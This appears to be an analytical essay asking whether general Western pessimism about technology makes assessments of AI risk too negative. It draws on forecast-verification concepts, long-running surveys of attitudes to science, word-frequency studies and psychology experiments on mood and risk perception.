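# Has Western pessimism about new technology biased assessments of AI, and how could one tell?

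## What is claimed, and what bias means here

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) range from lost jobs to human extinction. People often reply that Western societies have long feared new technology, that these fears have mostly not come true, and that judgments of AI are too negative for the same reason. The *bias hypothesis* is the claim that a general pessimism about new technology makes assessments of AI more negative than the evidence warrants. An *assessment* is any judgment of how harmful or beneficial a technology is, or how soon it will arrive, including answers to polls and estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

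### The claim and its premises

The economist Robin Hanson made a version of the claim in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette in April 2023, shortly after thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI work. He wrote that part of the fear is probably prejudice against the idea of a metal mind, and part is "simply fear of change", which grows because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. But he spent most of the essay answering particular fears on economic grounds. For instance, he argued that the firms and customers harmed when an AI misbehaves have good reason to test for misbehavior.

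In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, argues that the modern West has produced one popular prediction of technological doom after another since the First World War, and that AI is the latest. Landau-Taylor finds nothing similar before 1914. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. Then the war destroyed the belief in steady progress, and writers and statesmen across the West began to expect that ever better weapons would end civilization. Westerners have kept looking for a technological threat since then, though the technology they fear has changed several times.

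Landau-Taylor also describes how such a prediction spreads and fades. Intellectuals identify a process that would be fatal if it ran to its extreme, and some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

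Other writers explain the pessimism differently. In *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James A. Lewis likens fears about AI to the seventeenth-century fear of witches and says that democracies have become more risk-averse over the last thirty years. Journalistic accounts are blunter. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, argues that people have always panicked too much about new technology, and Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, takes comfort from that history.

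These writers agree about AI but disagree about where the fear comes from, so their accounts need different tests. If Hanson is right, the fear should appear wherever people face rapid change, whereas if Landau-Taylor is right, it should be a Western habit that began around 1918. Lewis's account points to a rise since the 1990s, though Lewis also recalls utopian predictions about the internet in those years.

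Put together, the claim comes to this argument:

1. Western societies have a standing pessimism about new technology.
2. Moods of this kind darken people's judgments of risk.
3. They made past assessments of new technologies too dark.
4. The mood reaches present assessments of AI.
5. So people should revise those assessments towards optimism.

None of these writers puts it quite this way, and Landau-Taylor does not go as far as the last line. He says that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which should be judged apart from the trend, and asks readers to wait for a complete argument before believing the newest prediction. He is asking for better evidence, not estimating that the danger is smaller by some amount.

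A *mood* here means a general feeling about technology or the future that many people share at one time and that is not a response to the particular technology they are judging. Someone who becomes afraid of AI by watching what it does is therefore not in a mood in this sense, however afraid they are. Premise 3 raises a similar problem. If past warnings were too dark because the scientists behind them used poor models, the record would look just as the bias hypothesis predicts, even though mood had nothing to do with it.

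### Pessimism and optimism about technology

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), John Danaher treats optimism and pessimism as stances, meaning sets of attitudes and beliefs that a person stays committed to over time. A pessimist believes that the bad prevails over the good, and an optimist believes the reverse. Techno-optimism is the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails. A strong techno-optimist thinks that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A weak one thinks only that the good may prevail by a small margin, with technology's help.

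In Danaher's analysis, a defence of techno-optimism needs a claim about the facts, a list of values, a judgment of the facts by those values, and a claim that technology is the reason for that judgment. Danaher notes that a defence of techno-pessimism has the same structure. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a technology and still take opposite sides because they value different things.

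Replying to Danaher in 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs objected that this definition leaves out people who firmly believe that technology will make the world much better but have no opinion on whether good outweighs evil overall. Such people, he argued, are surely techno-optimists. He proposes that an optimist about a technology is someone who, weighing how likely and how good or bad each possible outcome is, prefers the technology's arrival to the status quo. On this definition, a person who gives a technology an 80 percent chance of doing good and a 20 percent chance of ending humanity is a pessimist about it, despite thinking that it will probably turn out well. This definition suits the dispute over AI better than Danaher's, since so much of that dispute is about a modest chance of an enormous loss.

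Here, *techno-pessimism* is the view or disposition that new technology tends to do more harm than good, and *techno-optimism* is the view or disposition that technology does, or will do, more good than harm. Both concern technology in general, so a person can be a techno-optimist and still be pessimistic about AI. The bias hypothesis is a claim about how much the general attitude influences judgments of AI.

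Calling someone a technological optimist or pessimist does not show that they are mistaken. Johanna Ahola-Launonen, who studies technological hopes and fears, argues in Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political* that both outlooks mix evidence, emotion and values, and that people often treat optimism as the rational position without good reason. Danaher reports nearly the opposite experience among academics, who tend to regard techno-optimism as irrational. Both are probably right about the people they have encountered.

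Economists use "techno-pessimism" for a different belief, held by Robert Gordon, that the great inventions of the century after 1870 were one-off gains and that growth will stay slow. Joel Mokyr, by contrast, expects better scientific tools to keep new inventions coming. American Affairs' *It's So Over, We're So Back* opens with a 2011 book on stagnation by another such pessimist, Tyler Cowen. Pessimists of this kind have, if anything, a reason to doubt that AI will become powerful enough to be very dangerous.

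### Bias as an average error

To call someone biased is, in ordinary speech, to accuse them of prejudice. Forecasters use the word for something they can compute. In the US National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics*, bias is the difference between the mean of the forecasts and the mean of the observations, which equals the average of forecast minus outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that someone had given these probabilities that three new technologies would do serious harm:

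| Technology | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

The errors average +0.3, so the forecasts were on average 30 percentage points too pessimistic. Had all three technologies done harm, the same forecasts would have been about 37 points too optimistic. Pessimistic forecasts are therefore not evidence of bias by themselves, because the sign of the error depends on the outcomes. Three cases are also far too few to show bias. Even if the forecaster's probabilities were exactly right and the three outcomes were independent, at most one of the technologies would do harm about 29 percent of the time.

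*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) treats a forecast as an estimate of the outcome itself. It avoids comparing the forecast with the event's "true" probability because nobody ever observes that number.

*Noise* is error that varies from judgment to judgment and cancels out on average. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* gives the example of ten analysts who forecast a company's sales. If their average is two points too high, they have an optimistic bias, and the disagreement among them is noise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Averaging many people's forecasts reduces the noise but not the bias they share. If experts give wildly different probabilities for the same AI catastrophe, many of them must be far off, but we can't tell from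 their disagreement in which direction.

Forecasts can also be worthless without being biased. Landau-Taylor dismisses surveys of researchers' predictions about superhuman AI, arguing that such predictions carry no information about the event. If that is right, it makes sense to ignore the numbers rather than shift them towards optimism.

In an interview for UBS, the Swiss bank, Kahneman pointed out that psychologists also use "bias" for a mechanism in the mind that produces errors, which is "not the same thing as an average error". The bias hypothesis claims both that assessments of AI are too pessimistic on average and that a general pessimism about new technology is the reason. Either kind of bias could exist without the other. General pessimism might make assessments more pessimistic while commercial hopes made them more optimistic by the same amount, leaving no average error. Or experts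 might all be too pessimistic because they share a mistaken technical assumption.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 percent chance, about one in five of them occurs. (In weather forecasting, NOAA's glossary treats the term as another name for reliability.) A forecaster can have no overall bias and still be badly calibrated. For example, someone might say 90 percent for events that happen 70 percent of the time, and 10 percent for events that happen 30 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel, yet this person badly underrates the unlikely events. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe are low probabilities, so an average over forecasts of every size could hide an error in that range.

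### Justified worry, caution and opinion

A pessimistic assessment can be correct, or it can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, since a 30 percent risk fails to materialize 70 percent of the time. To show bias, one needs either a series of outcomes to compare with the assessments or some sign that people are responding to something other than the technology.

Caution is different again, because it is a value and not an error. The National Weather Service glossary includes a simple model of when to take precautions. Protection costs C whether or not the bad event happens, and going without it costs L if the event does happen. If the event has probability p, protection is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. Two people can therefore agree that a technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about regulating it. If one thinks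 the disaster would be a hundred times as bad as the cost of preventing it, any probability above 1 percent justifies action. If the other thinks it would be ten times as bad, only a probability above 10 percent does.

Lewis's remark in CSIS that risk-averse societies are "prone to perceiving danger where there is none" conflates disliking risk with overestimating it. Someone can dislike risk and still judge its size accurately. Risk aversion may cause people to misjudge risk, but that claim needs separate evidence.

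People also sometimes say a danger is greater than they believe it is, to get others to act. The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgment, how well it matches events, and how useful it is to someone making a decision (his scheme appears on the website of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research). A campaigner who exaggerates is being insincere, and a change in public mood would not fix that.

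Much of the evidence about attitudes to AI comes from polls, and bias in these answers can't be calculated by comparing them with outcomes. About half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, an article for the Pew Research Center. That answer describes the balance of two feelings and doesn't predict a particular event or date, so nothing that happens later could show it to be wrong. A person might give it while expecting AI to do good on the whole, perhaps because their own job is at stake.

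By contrast, anyone can score a probability once the outcome is known. If someone gives a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a specified disaster by 2035, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, will be 0.01 if there is no disaster by then and 0.81 if there is. One score proves little, but we could learn a good deal about a forecaster from a few hundred scores across many questions.

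### Public opinion, expert probabilities and policy

The bias hypothesis might be about any of three things, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

When applied to public opinion, the claim that pessimism has biased assessments of AI has to be a causal one, because poll answers about worry cannot be too pessimistic in the way a forecast can. It means that people would worry less about AI if they felt better about technology, or the future, in general. When applied to expert probabilities, it is a claim about error in the strict sense. That error is hard to measure because the most important forecasts concern events that have not happened, and some concern events that would leave nobody alive to check the forecasts.

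Many proponents care most about policy. Lewis fears that governments will write rules for predicted harms and stifle innovation. An editorial line above City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) makes the same complaint about predictions that the sky is falling. In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson cites nuclear power as a precedent, arguing that regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept most of its potential out of reach for seventy years. But a regulation combines an estimate of danger with a decision about how much danger to accept and a good deal of bargaining. Legislators can overregulate a technology whose risks the experts estimated correctly, or leave alone one that frightens most voters. So even if Hanson is right about nuclear regulation, it does not follow that engineers overestimated the chance of a reactor accident.

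## Are Western societies pessimistic about new technology?

Most people in Western countries tell pollsters that science does more good than harm, and most Americans have said so every time they have been surveyed on the question since 1979. So pessimism about technology is not the majority opinion in the West, though it could still exist in a weaker form. Westerners might be less enthusiastic than people elsewhere, or more uneasy than they used to be, or the pessimism might be found mainly among people who write books. There is some evidence for each possibility, but most of it has problems.

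### Surveys of opinion about science

Americans were reminded that scientific research has produced both benefits and harmful results, and were asked which have been greater on balance. *Public assessment of benefits and harms of scientific research* (2020), by the National Science Board, lists the answers from 18 survey rounds between 1979 and 2018. The board oversees the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. In every round, between 68 and 79 percent of people said the benefits were strongly or slightly greater. The figure was 70 percent in 1979 and 74 percent in 2018.

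The share who thought the harms were greater averaged about 14 percent up to 2004 and about 8 percent from 2006 on. This drop is more likely to come from a change of survey than from growing optimism, because the General Social Survey took over the question in 2006. Between 2004 and 2006 the share who said that benefits and harms were about equal jumped from 3 to 17 percent, and opinion seldom moves that fast. Bauer (2008), in *Survey research and the public understanding of science*, warns that people who are not offered a neutral answer have to take positions they do not hold.

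More recent American evidence comes from three other questions, which NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, repeated in September 2025 for *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025). The share of Americans who agreed that science changes our way of life too fast fell from 41 percent in 1998 to 29 percent in 2025, and agreement that scientists pry into things they should leave alone fell from 33 to 27 percent. Support for federally funded research without immediate benefits also fell, from over 90 percent in 2006 to 77 percent, but someone can oppose the spending without thinking that the research does harm. The 1998 interviews were face to face, whereas 94 percent of the 2025 respondents answered online, and people may be franker with a web form than with an interviewer. Even so, these results show no sign that Americans have grown more afraid of science.

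The European evidence is less clear. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, has asked people whether they agree that the benefits of science are greater than any harmful effects. According to the National Science Board's *Public Attitudes About Science-Related Issues* (2004), agreement fell 11 points to 50 percent between 1992 and 2001. That is the largest move towards pessimism in any of these series. But Eurobarometer's *Europeans, Science & Technology*, its report on a 2005 survey, puts agreement at 52 percent and describes it as "unchanged since 1992".

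These accounts conflict. The first implies that 61 percent agreed in 1992, and the second implies that 52 percent did. The gap could arise if one of them left out people with no opinion. The answer options also probably changed between 2001 and 2005. About a quarter of Europeans disagreed with the statement in 2001 and only 14 percent in 2005, but in 2005 another 29 percent chose "neither agree nor disagree", an option that does not appear in the tables for similar statements in Eurobarometer's *Europeans, science and technology* (2001).

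The 11-point drop is weak evidence of a general decline in European optimism, because other answers became more positive over the whole period. In 1992, 63 percent of Europeans agreed that science and technology would bring more opportunities for future generations, and by 2005 this had risen to 77 percent. By 2001, Europeans no longer believed that science could solve everything, if they ever had. For instance, 52 percent rejected the idea that it would help to eliminate poverty and famine, but a person can reject that idea and still be optimistic about technology.

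Europeans' enthusiasm for science and technology seems to have cooled since 2005, when 78 percent agreed that science and technology make our lives healthier, easier and more comfortable. In Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), which reports interviews from autumn 2024, 67 percent agreed, 22 percent were neutral and only 10 percent disagreed. In the same survey, 83 percent called the overall influence of science and technology positive, down 3 points from 2021, and the share calling it very positive fell from 21 to 15 percent.

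Europeans worry much more than Americans about the speed of change. In 2001, 61 percent of Europeans said that science makes our way of life change too fast, against 38 percent of Americans. In 2024 the European figure was 63 percent, almost the same as in 2001. Eurobarometer reports a rise of 6 points since 2021, but in 2021 it interviewed people over the web in some countries because of the pandemic. The three largest rises in the EU were in Ireland, Estonia and Belgium, where the method of interviewing had changed completely.

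Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2002 survey by Virginia Commonwealth University, 86 percent of Americans agreed that developments in science had helped make society better. In the following year's survey, 55 percent agreed that research had caused at least as many problems for society as it had solved. Bauer notes that people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, so agreement with a gloomy statement is weak evidence of pessimism. But some Americans probably did believe both statements, because someone can think that science has improved life overall and also caused many problems.

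### Opinions about particular technologies

Approving of science is different from approving of new technology. In 2001, 72 percent of Americans thought that the benefits of scientific research outweighed the harms. But no National Science Foundation survey up to that year had found a majority who thought the same of genetic engineering, and support for it had declined slightly since 1985. Proponents of the bias hypothesis could fairly object that the long-running surveys measure attitudes to science rather than to new technology.

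Since 1991, European surveys have asked whether particular technologies will improve our way of life over the next twenty years. The 2010 survey asked about eight, including solar power, nuclear energy and nanotechnology. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) reports that people in the European Union expected, on average, 4.9 of the eight to improve life and 1.1 to make it worse. Even Austrians, the least optimistic of the 32 nationalities surveyed, expected 3.8 to improve life and 2.1 to make it worse. The choice of technologies affects these averages, since almost everyone likes solar power, but a public that disliked new technology in general would not give these answers.

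The table shows the percentage of people in the EU who expected a good effect from each of three technologies. The 2002 figures come from the National Science Board, the 2010 figures from the European Commission, and the last two columns from Eurobarometer.

| Technology | 2002 | 2010 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 27 | 39 | 46 | 56 |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 44 | 53 | 70 | 67 |
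| Space exploration | 50s | 47 | 69 | 65 |

Changes in the surveys probably explain some of the jump between 2010 and 2021. There is no obvious reason why the share of Europeans expecting benefits from space exploration would rise by 22 percentage points. The later surveys let people choose between a "very" positive effect and a milder one, which may have drawn in the undecided, and the EU's membership also changed. But the share expecting benefits from nuclear energy rose in every interval between surveys, including those in which the share for space exploration fell.

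Support for genetically modified (GM) food, by contrast, fell, with fluctuations, between 1996 and 2010, when opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. Over part of the same period, Europeans became more favourable to nuclear power. A general mood ought to push opinions of different technologies in the same direction, but these diverged. Opinions diverged again between 2021 and 2024, when expectations of nuclear energy rose by 10 points while those of vaccines fell by 9 and those of AI by 6. A general mood might still account for a small part of each opinion, but clearly not for most of it.

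Europeans also distinguish between uses of a single technology. In 2010, 64 percent approved of gene therapy, which alters human genes, but only 27 percent supported GM food. When interviewers described an apple modified with genes from other apples or closely related plants, 55 percent were in favour, but only 33 percent favoured one with genes from an unrelated species. Opponents of GM food told interviewers it was unsafe, useless to them and unnatural. They may have been wrong about its safety, but these are objections to GM food in particular.

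Support for GM crops and foods fell fastest between 1996 and 1999. The European Commission describes those years as a crisis of confidence in technology and regulation, caused by mad cow disease, contaminated blood and other failures. This is the most promising episode for the bias hypothesis, since neither mad cow disease nor contaminated blood involved modified crops. Distrust may have spread from those failures to GM crops. If so, the distrust had a known cause and was fairly brief. Trust in the biotechnology industry and its regulators had largely recovered by 2010, although support for GM food had not.

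### Comparisons between countries

In the 1990s the social psychologist Martin Bauer and colleagues proposed the *post-industrial hypothesis* to explain why rich societies might become less enthusiastic about science. The hypothesis is that people in a country still industrializing see science as the way to prosperity, and the more they know about it the more they support it, so support rises as the country develops. Once the country is rich, people take the benefits for granted and pay more attention to the drawbacks. Their attitudes become ambivalent and depend on the issue, and knowing more about science no longer makes them much more favourable to it.

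Bauer, John Durant and Geoffrey Evans based the distinction between industrial and post-industrial attitudes to science on a 1989 Eurobarometer survey of the twelve countries then in the European Community, which ranged from Portugal and Greece to West Germany and Denmark. Interest in science, knowledge of it and approval of it correlate strongly in the industrial pattern, but weakly or not at all in the post-industrial one. Later comparisons fit this to some extent. Bauer (2009), in *Indicators of the Science Society Relationship*, reports that knowledge of science and positive attitudes go together in India, whereas in the European Union the more knowledgeable countries are less enthusiastic.

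That last result holds for countries but not for individuals. Within Europe, people who answer more science questions correctly are more likely to believe in the benefits of science. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research*, find that this correlation is small, that well-informed people differ more among themselves than less-informed people do, and that knowledge predicts little or nothing on controversial subjects.

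The original study also relied on a survey from a single year, which can compare Portugal with Denmark but can't show that Portuguese opinion will come to resemble Danish opinion. The European Commission concedes that the evidence for such long-term changes in values is "not overwhelming", and adds that a recession can reverse them by making people think about jobs again.

Nisbet and Nisbet made a much larger comparison in *The Public Face of Science Across the World*, using World Values Survey answers from 81,000 people in 54 countries, collected between 2010 and 2014. They measured optimism on a ten-point scale with three questions, such as whether science and technology have made the world better off. A second scale measured reservations, such as the belief that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith.

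Every country averaged at least 6 out of 10 for optimism. Of the 19 most optimistic, 17 were Muslim-majority countries or had belonged to the Soviet Union or its bloc, and the other two were Rwanda and China. The United States scored 7.2 for optimism and 5.0 for reservations. Several rich countries, including Japan, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, had some of the lowest scores for reservations. These low scores count against the idea that wealth makes people fear science, although the reservations scale is the less reliable of the two and mostly concerns faith and morality.

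Nisbet and Nisbet then estimated how strongly each feature of a country predicts its people's optimism, holding the other features constant. Each effect below is the number of standard deviations by which optimism shifts when that feature rises by one standard deviation.

- Scientific and technological output, such as patents and papers: +0.17
- Human development, which combines health, education and living standards: −0.16
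- A Soviet or Eastern Bloc past: +0.15

People in more democratic countries were also less optimistic, while people in Muslim-majority countries were more optimistic. On this evidence, rich and free societies are somewhat less enthusiastic about science, as the post-industrial hypothesis predicts. But human development and scientific output are closely correlated (the first accounts for 71 percent of the variation in the second), and their effects are opposite and almost equal in size. The effects therefore roughly cancel out in countries that are well above average on both, as most Western countries are. Separating the effects of two such closely related variables is also hard with 54 cases.

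The results for reservations support the hypothesis less. Nisbet and Nisbet write in their introduction that residents of wealthier countries have greater reservations, but in their statistical model human development does not predict reservations. Wealth seems to matter for particular groups instead. The least educated people in the richest countries have many more reservations than the least educated in poor ones, perhaps because they expect to lose their jobs to automation.

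"Western" is a poor category for describing attitudes to science and technology. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, 74 percent of Norwegians agreed that the benefits of science are greater than its harms, compared with 39 percent of the Dutch, though both countries are rich Western democracies. Communist history doesn't explain everything either. In 2024, Romania had the least favourable view of science and technology in the EU, with 65 percent calling their influence positive, while Sweden had the most favourable, with 94 percent.

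Americans and Europeans also differ in their views of science. In 2001, 72 percent of Americans and 50 percent of Europeans put the benefits of science ahead of the harms. Part of this gap may be due to wording, because the Americans had to weigh benefits against harms while the Europeans had to agree or disagree with a statement. But when both groups were given the same statement, that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable, Americans were still 15 percentage points more likely to agree.

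Economic growth might explain more than wealth does. People who have watched their living standards double within twenty years have an obvious reason to like technology, whether or not they are rich yet. That would fit China. The 54-country study didn't test this possibility, because none of its five country-level measures captures how fast an economy is growing. It did find that individuals who felt economically secure and were satisfied with their finances were more optimistic about science, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

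### Word counts from books

Surveys of this kind go back only a few decades, so some writers have looked for evidence of attitudes in books. In January 2024 John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, published an analysis of word frequencies in Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned volumes. He found that words about progress and the future had become about 25 percent less common in Western books since the 1960s, while words about threat, risk and worry had become several times more common. He concluded that the West was moving from a culture of progress to one of caution.

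For each year, Google publishes how often a given word appears in its scanned books, as a share of all the words in them. That share can change because authors write differently or because Google has scanned a different mix of books. Suppose a phrase appears 20 times per million words in novels and 5 times per million in other books. If novels make up 20 percent of the text, the overall rate is 8 per million. If their share rises to 60 percent, the rate rises to 14 per million, a 75 percent increase, even though no author has changed how they write.

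A dispute in 2021 was about this problem. Johan Bollen and colleagues had published a paper in the journal PNAS on "cognitive distortions", the exaggerated and negative ways of thinking that psychologists associate with depression. They counted short phrases typical of such thinking in more than 14 million books in English, Spanish and German from the previous 125 years. The phrases had surged since the 1980s, above their levels during the Great Depression and both world wars. Bollen and colleagues suggested that whole societies had shifted towards the language of depression, and argued that changes in the Google sample did not explain the rise.

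Benjamin Schmidt, Steven Piantadosi and Kyle Mahowald replied in the same journal that changes in the sample did explain the surge. Fiction makes up a growing share of the collection's more recent books, and novels are full of the personal, conversational phrases that Bollen and colleagues had counted. If they are right, the surge reflects a change in Google's sources and is not evidence about anyone's state of mind. Bollen and colleagues defended their result in another reply.

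The criticism also applies, though less certainly, to Burn-Murdoch's analysis. Characters in novels worry a great deal and seldom discuss progress, so a growing share of fiction could produce both trends he found. But in the example above, novels use the phrase four times as often as other books, so even a complete switch to novels would raise the rate at most fourfold. A change in the mix can therefore produce a several-fold rise only if some kinds of book use the words many times more often than others do. That may well be true of "risk", which is a technical term in medicine and finance. Counting the words within one kind of book at a time could settle much of this.

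Even if the trend is real, it concerns vocabulary in general. A book about insurance or heart disease may mention risk often without being pessimistic about technology. But Americans' approval of science, as measured in surveys, also hardly changed between 1979 and 2018, a period that covers most of the supposed decline. Perhaps only authors, not their readers, became gloomier. That would still matter for the bias hypothesis, since the people who write about AI's dangers are more like authors than like the average survey respondent.

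### When pessimism is supposed to have begun

Writers who believe that the West turned pessimistic disagree by more than fifty years about when it happened. Landau-Taylor dates the change to 1914, based on the predictions of doom that followed the First World War. Those predictions come from prominent people who left a written record, and are little evidence of what a farmer or a typist thought of electricity in 1925.

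The argument that the West lost faith in progress in 1945 rests on the atomic bomb, which gave everyone a concrete reason to fear what scientists could do. Yet an essay published by OpenMind, a website run by the Spanish bank BBVA, describes the years just after the Second World War as the last time that optimism about science was generally taken for granted, at least in the United States. Its main evidence is *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, argued for government funding of science. Bush was a member of the elite, and he finished the report a few weeks before Hiroshima. But it shaped American science policy for years afterwards, which would be surprising if the country had lost faith in progress in 1914 or in August 1945.

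The word counts support the late 1960s, but they have the problems just described. Surveys don't show which of the three dates is right. The earliest national survey of attitudes to science that Bauer lists is an American one from 1957. The next two, one French and one American, date from 1972, and the regular American series starts in 1979. If Americans had lost some of their enthusiasm around 1968 and never recovered it, the line from 1979 onwards would be just as flat as it is, with about 70 percent of them still thinking that science did more good than harm.

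Western societies may also not have turned pessimistic at any single point. Bauer mentions studies of newspapers over the past hundred years that found both long cycles and trends in how the press covers science. If public feeling about technology rises and falls in the same way, the date a writer gives for the start of pessimism will depend largely on which peak they start from.

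## How feelings and familiarity affect judgments of risk

The bias hypothesis requires both that Western societies are pessimistic about technology and that this pessimism changes how dangerous people think a technology is. Psychologists have studied the second premise since the 1980s, mostly by briefly altering people's feelings, or by changing what they know about a technology, and then asking them to judge it. The results give premise 2 some support, but the effects are often small and depend on which feeling is involved.

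### Moods with an unrelated cause

An *incidental mood* is a feeling caused by something unrelated to what a person is judging. For example, bad weather might put someone in a mood that makes them think AI is more dangerous. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky described four experiments on these moods in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*. Participants read short newspaper-style reports and then estimated how common various misfortunes were, including deaths from particular causes. Reading about a tragic event raised estimates for many different risks, and reading a happy story lowered them by a comparable amount.

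Johnson and Tversky found that a sad report did not affect readers' estimates of similar risks more than their estimates of other risks. They had expected a report of a death from cancer, for example, to change estimates of deaths from other diseases more than estimates of deaths in floods. The result suggests that the reports changed the estimates by changing readers' mood, not by teaching them about a particular danger.

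This is the best laboratory support for premise 2. Because gloom spreads to dissimilar risks as well as similar ones, a bad mood with almost any cause, such as a war or a recession, could lead people to judge AI more harshly.

But the same result is a problem for the bias hypothesis. A mood that spreads so widely should raise estimates of the risks of burglary and heart disease as well as those of AI, which would make it general pessimism rather than pessimism about technology. General pessimism also doesn't easily explain why Europeans' opinions of different technologies have diverged.

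The experiments don't show that the sad readers were too pessimistic, either. Someone who had been underestimating a risk would become more accurate after a sad story raised their estimate. The effect of the happy story implies that a society in a good mood, perhaps during a stock-market boom, would lower its estimates of risk.

In most experiments on health hazards and life events over the next two decades, people in good moods again gave more optimistic estimates than people in bad moods, although angry people often gave optimistic estimates too.

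### Feelings about the technology itself

People also have feelings about the hazard they are judging. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Slovic reviewed the results in *Science* in 1987. Two groups of qualities accounted for most of the differences between hazards. *Dread* combines a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called "unknown risk", combines being new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more the public dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was. Unfamiliarity was less closely related to perceived risk.

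Dread can be a reasonable response to a technology. One that could kill a million people at once, whether or not they chose to use it, is worse in some respects than one that kills the same number of willing users over a century. Slovic found that experts judged riskiness largely by the number of deaths a hazard causes each year. This measure works well for cars but helps little with a technology that has killed few people so far and might kill a great many later.

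Slovic and others later proposed that people use an *affect heuristic*, judging something's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. This would explain the old puzzle of why people who think a technology is risky usually think its benefits are small. The pattern is puzzling because technologies that are both dangerous and useless tend not to stay in use, so among those that do, high risk should go with high benefit if the two are related at all.

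Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides and air travel. Some had about five seconds for each rating, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on their feelings. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings, calculated for each item across students, averaged −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for those who could take their time. However, the sample was small, and when the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

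In the second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a passage about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated both again. One passage described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning any benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61, and also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

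Responses varied a good deal around these averages. The passages changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of all cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45 percent of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 23 percent, and stayed the same in the rest.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment online with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. The table shows how much participants changed their rating of the quality the passage did not discuss.

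| Passage | Rating of | Predicted change | Actual change, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Most of the original finding held up, but learning that a technology has few benefits did not make people think it riskier. In the original study, too, low-benefit passages about nuclear power and food preservatives had not raised perceived risk as predicted. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such passages may arouse little feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous. If this applies to AI, people who decide that it is overhyped will not fear it more for that reason.

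Praise, by contrast, did lower judged risk. A company that advertises how much its AI can do for customers might therefore make the product seem safer without offering any evidence about safety. The affect heuristic can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic about a technology, depending on whether they like it.

Neither team showed that feelings cause these changes. Efendic and colleagues point out that people might instead be relying on examples they can easily remember, or treating "risky" as another word for "bad".

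The American participants in the replication also reported how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. The inverse link between risk and benefit ratings was somewhat stronger among those who felt better. Few participants felt bad, so the result provides little evidence about gloomy people, and it conflicts with an experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) in which a bad mood strengthened the link. It also concerns how closely the two ratings move together, whereas the bias hypothesis depends on gloomy people rating technologies as riskier.

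Most of this research is about feelings towards a particular technology, whereas the bias hypothesis is about a general mood. The affect heuristic would support the hypothesis only if general pessimism made people dislike AI, and neither of these teams tested whether it does.

### Fear and anger

Pessimism can involve several different feelings. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fear and anger have opposite effects on judgments of risk, although both are unpleasant. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates and preferred safe choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and preferred risky choices, much as happy people did. The pattern appeared both in comparisons of people with different temperaments and when the emotions were induced in an experiment.

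Their explanation, called the *appraisal-tendency framework*, is that each emotion comes with a way of seeing events, which people carry over to unrelated questions. Frightened people feel uncertain and unable to control what happens, while angry people tend to feel sure of what is going on and able to do something about it. If this is right, a gloomy society would not necessarily overestimate danger. A public angry with technology companies might even be overconfident about its ability to handle what they build.

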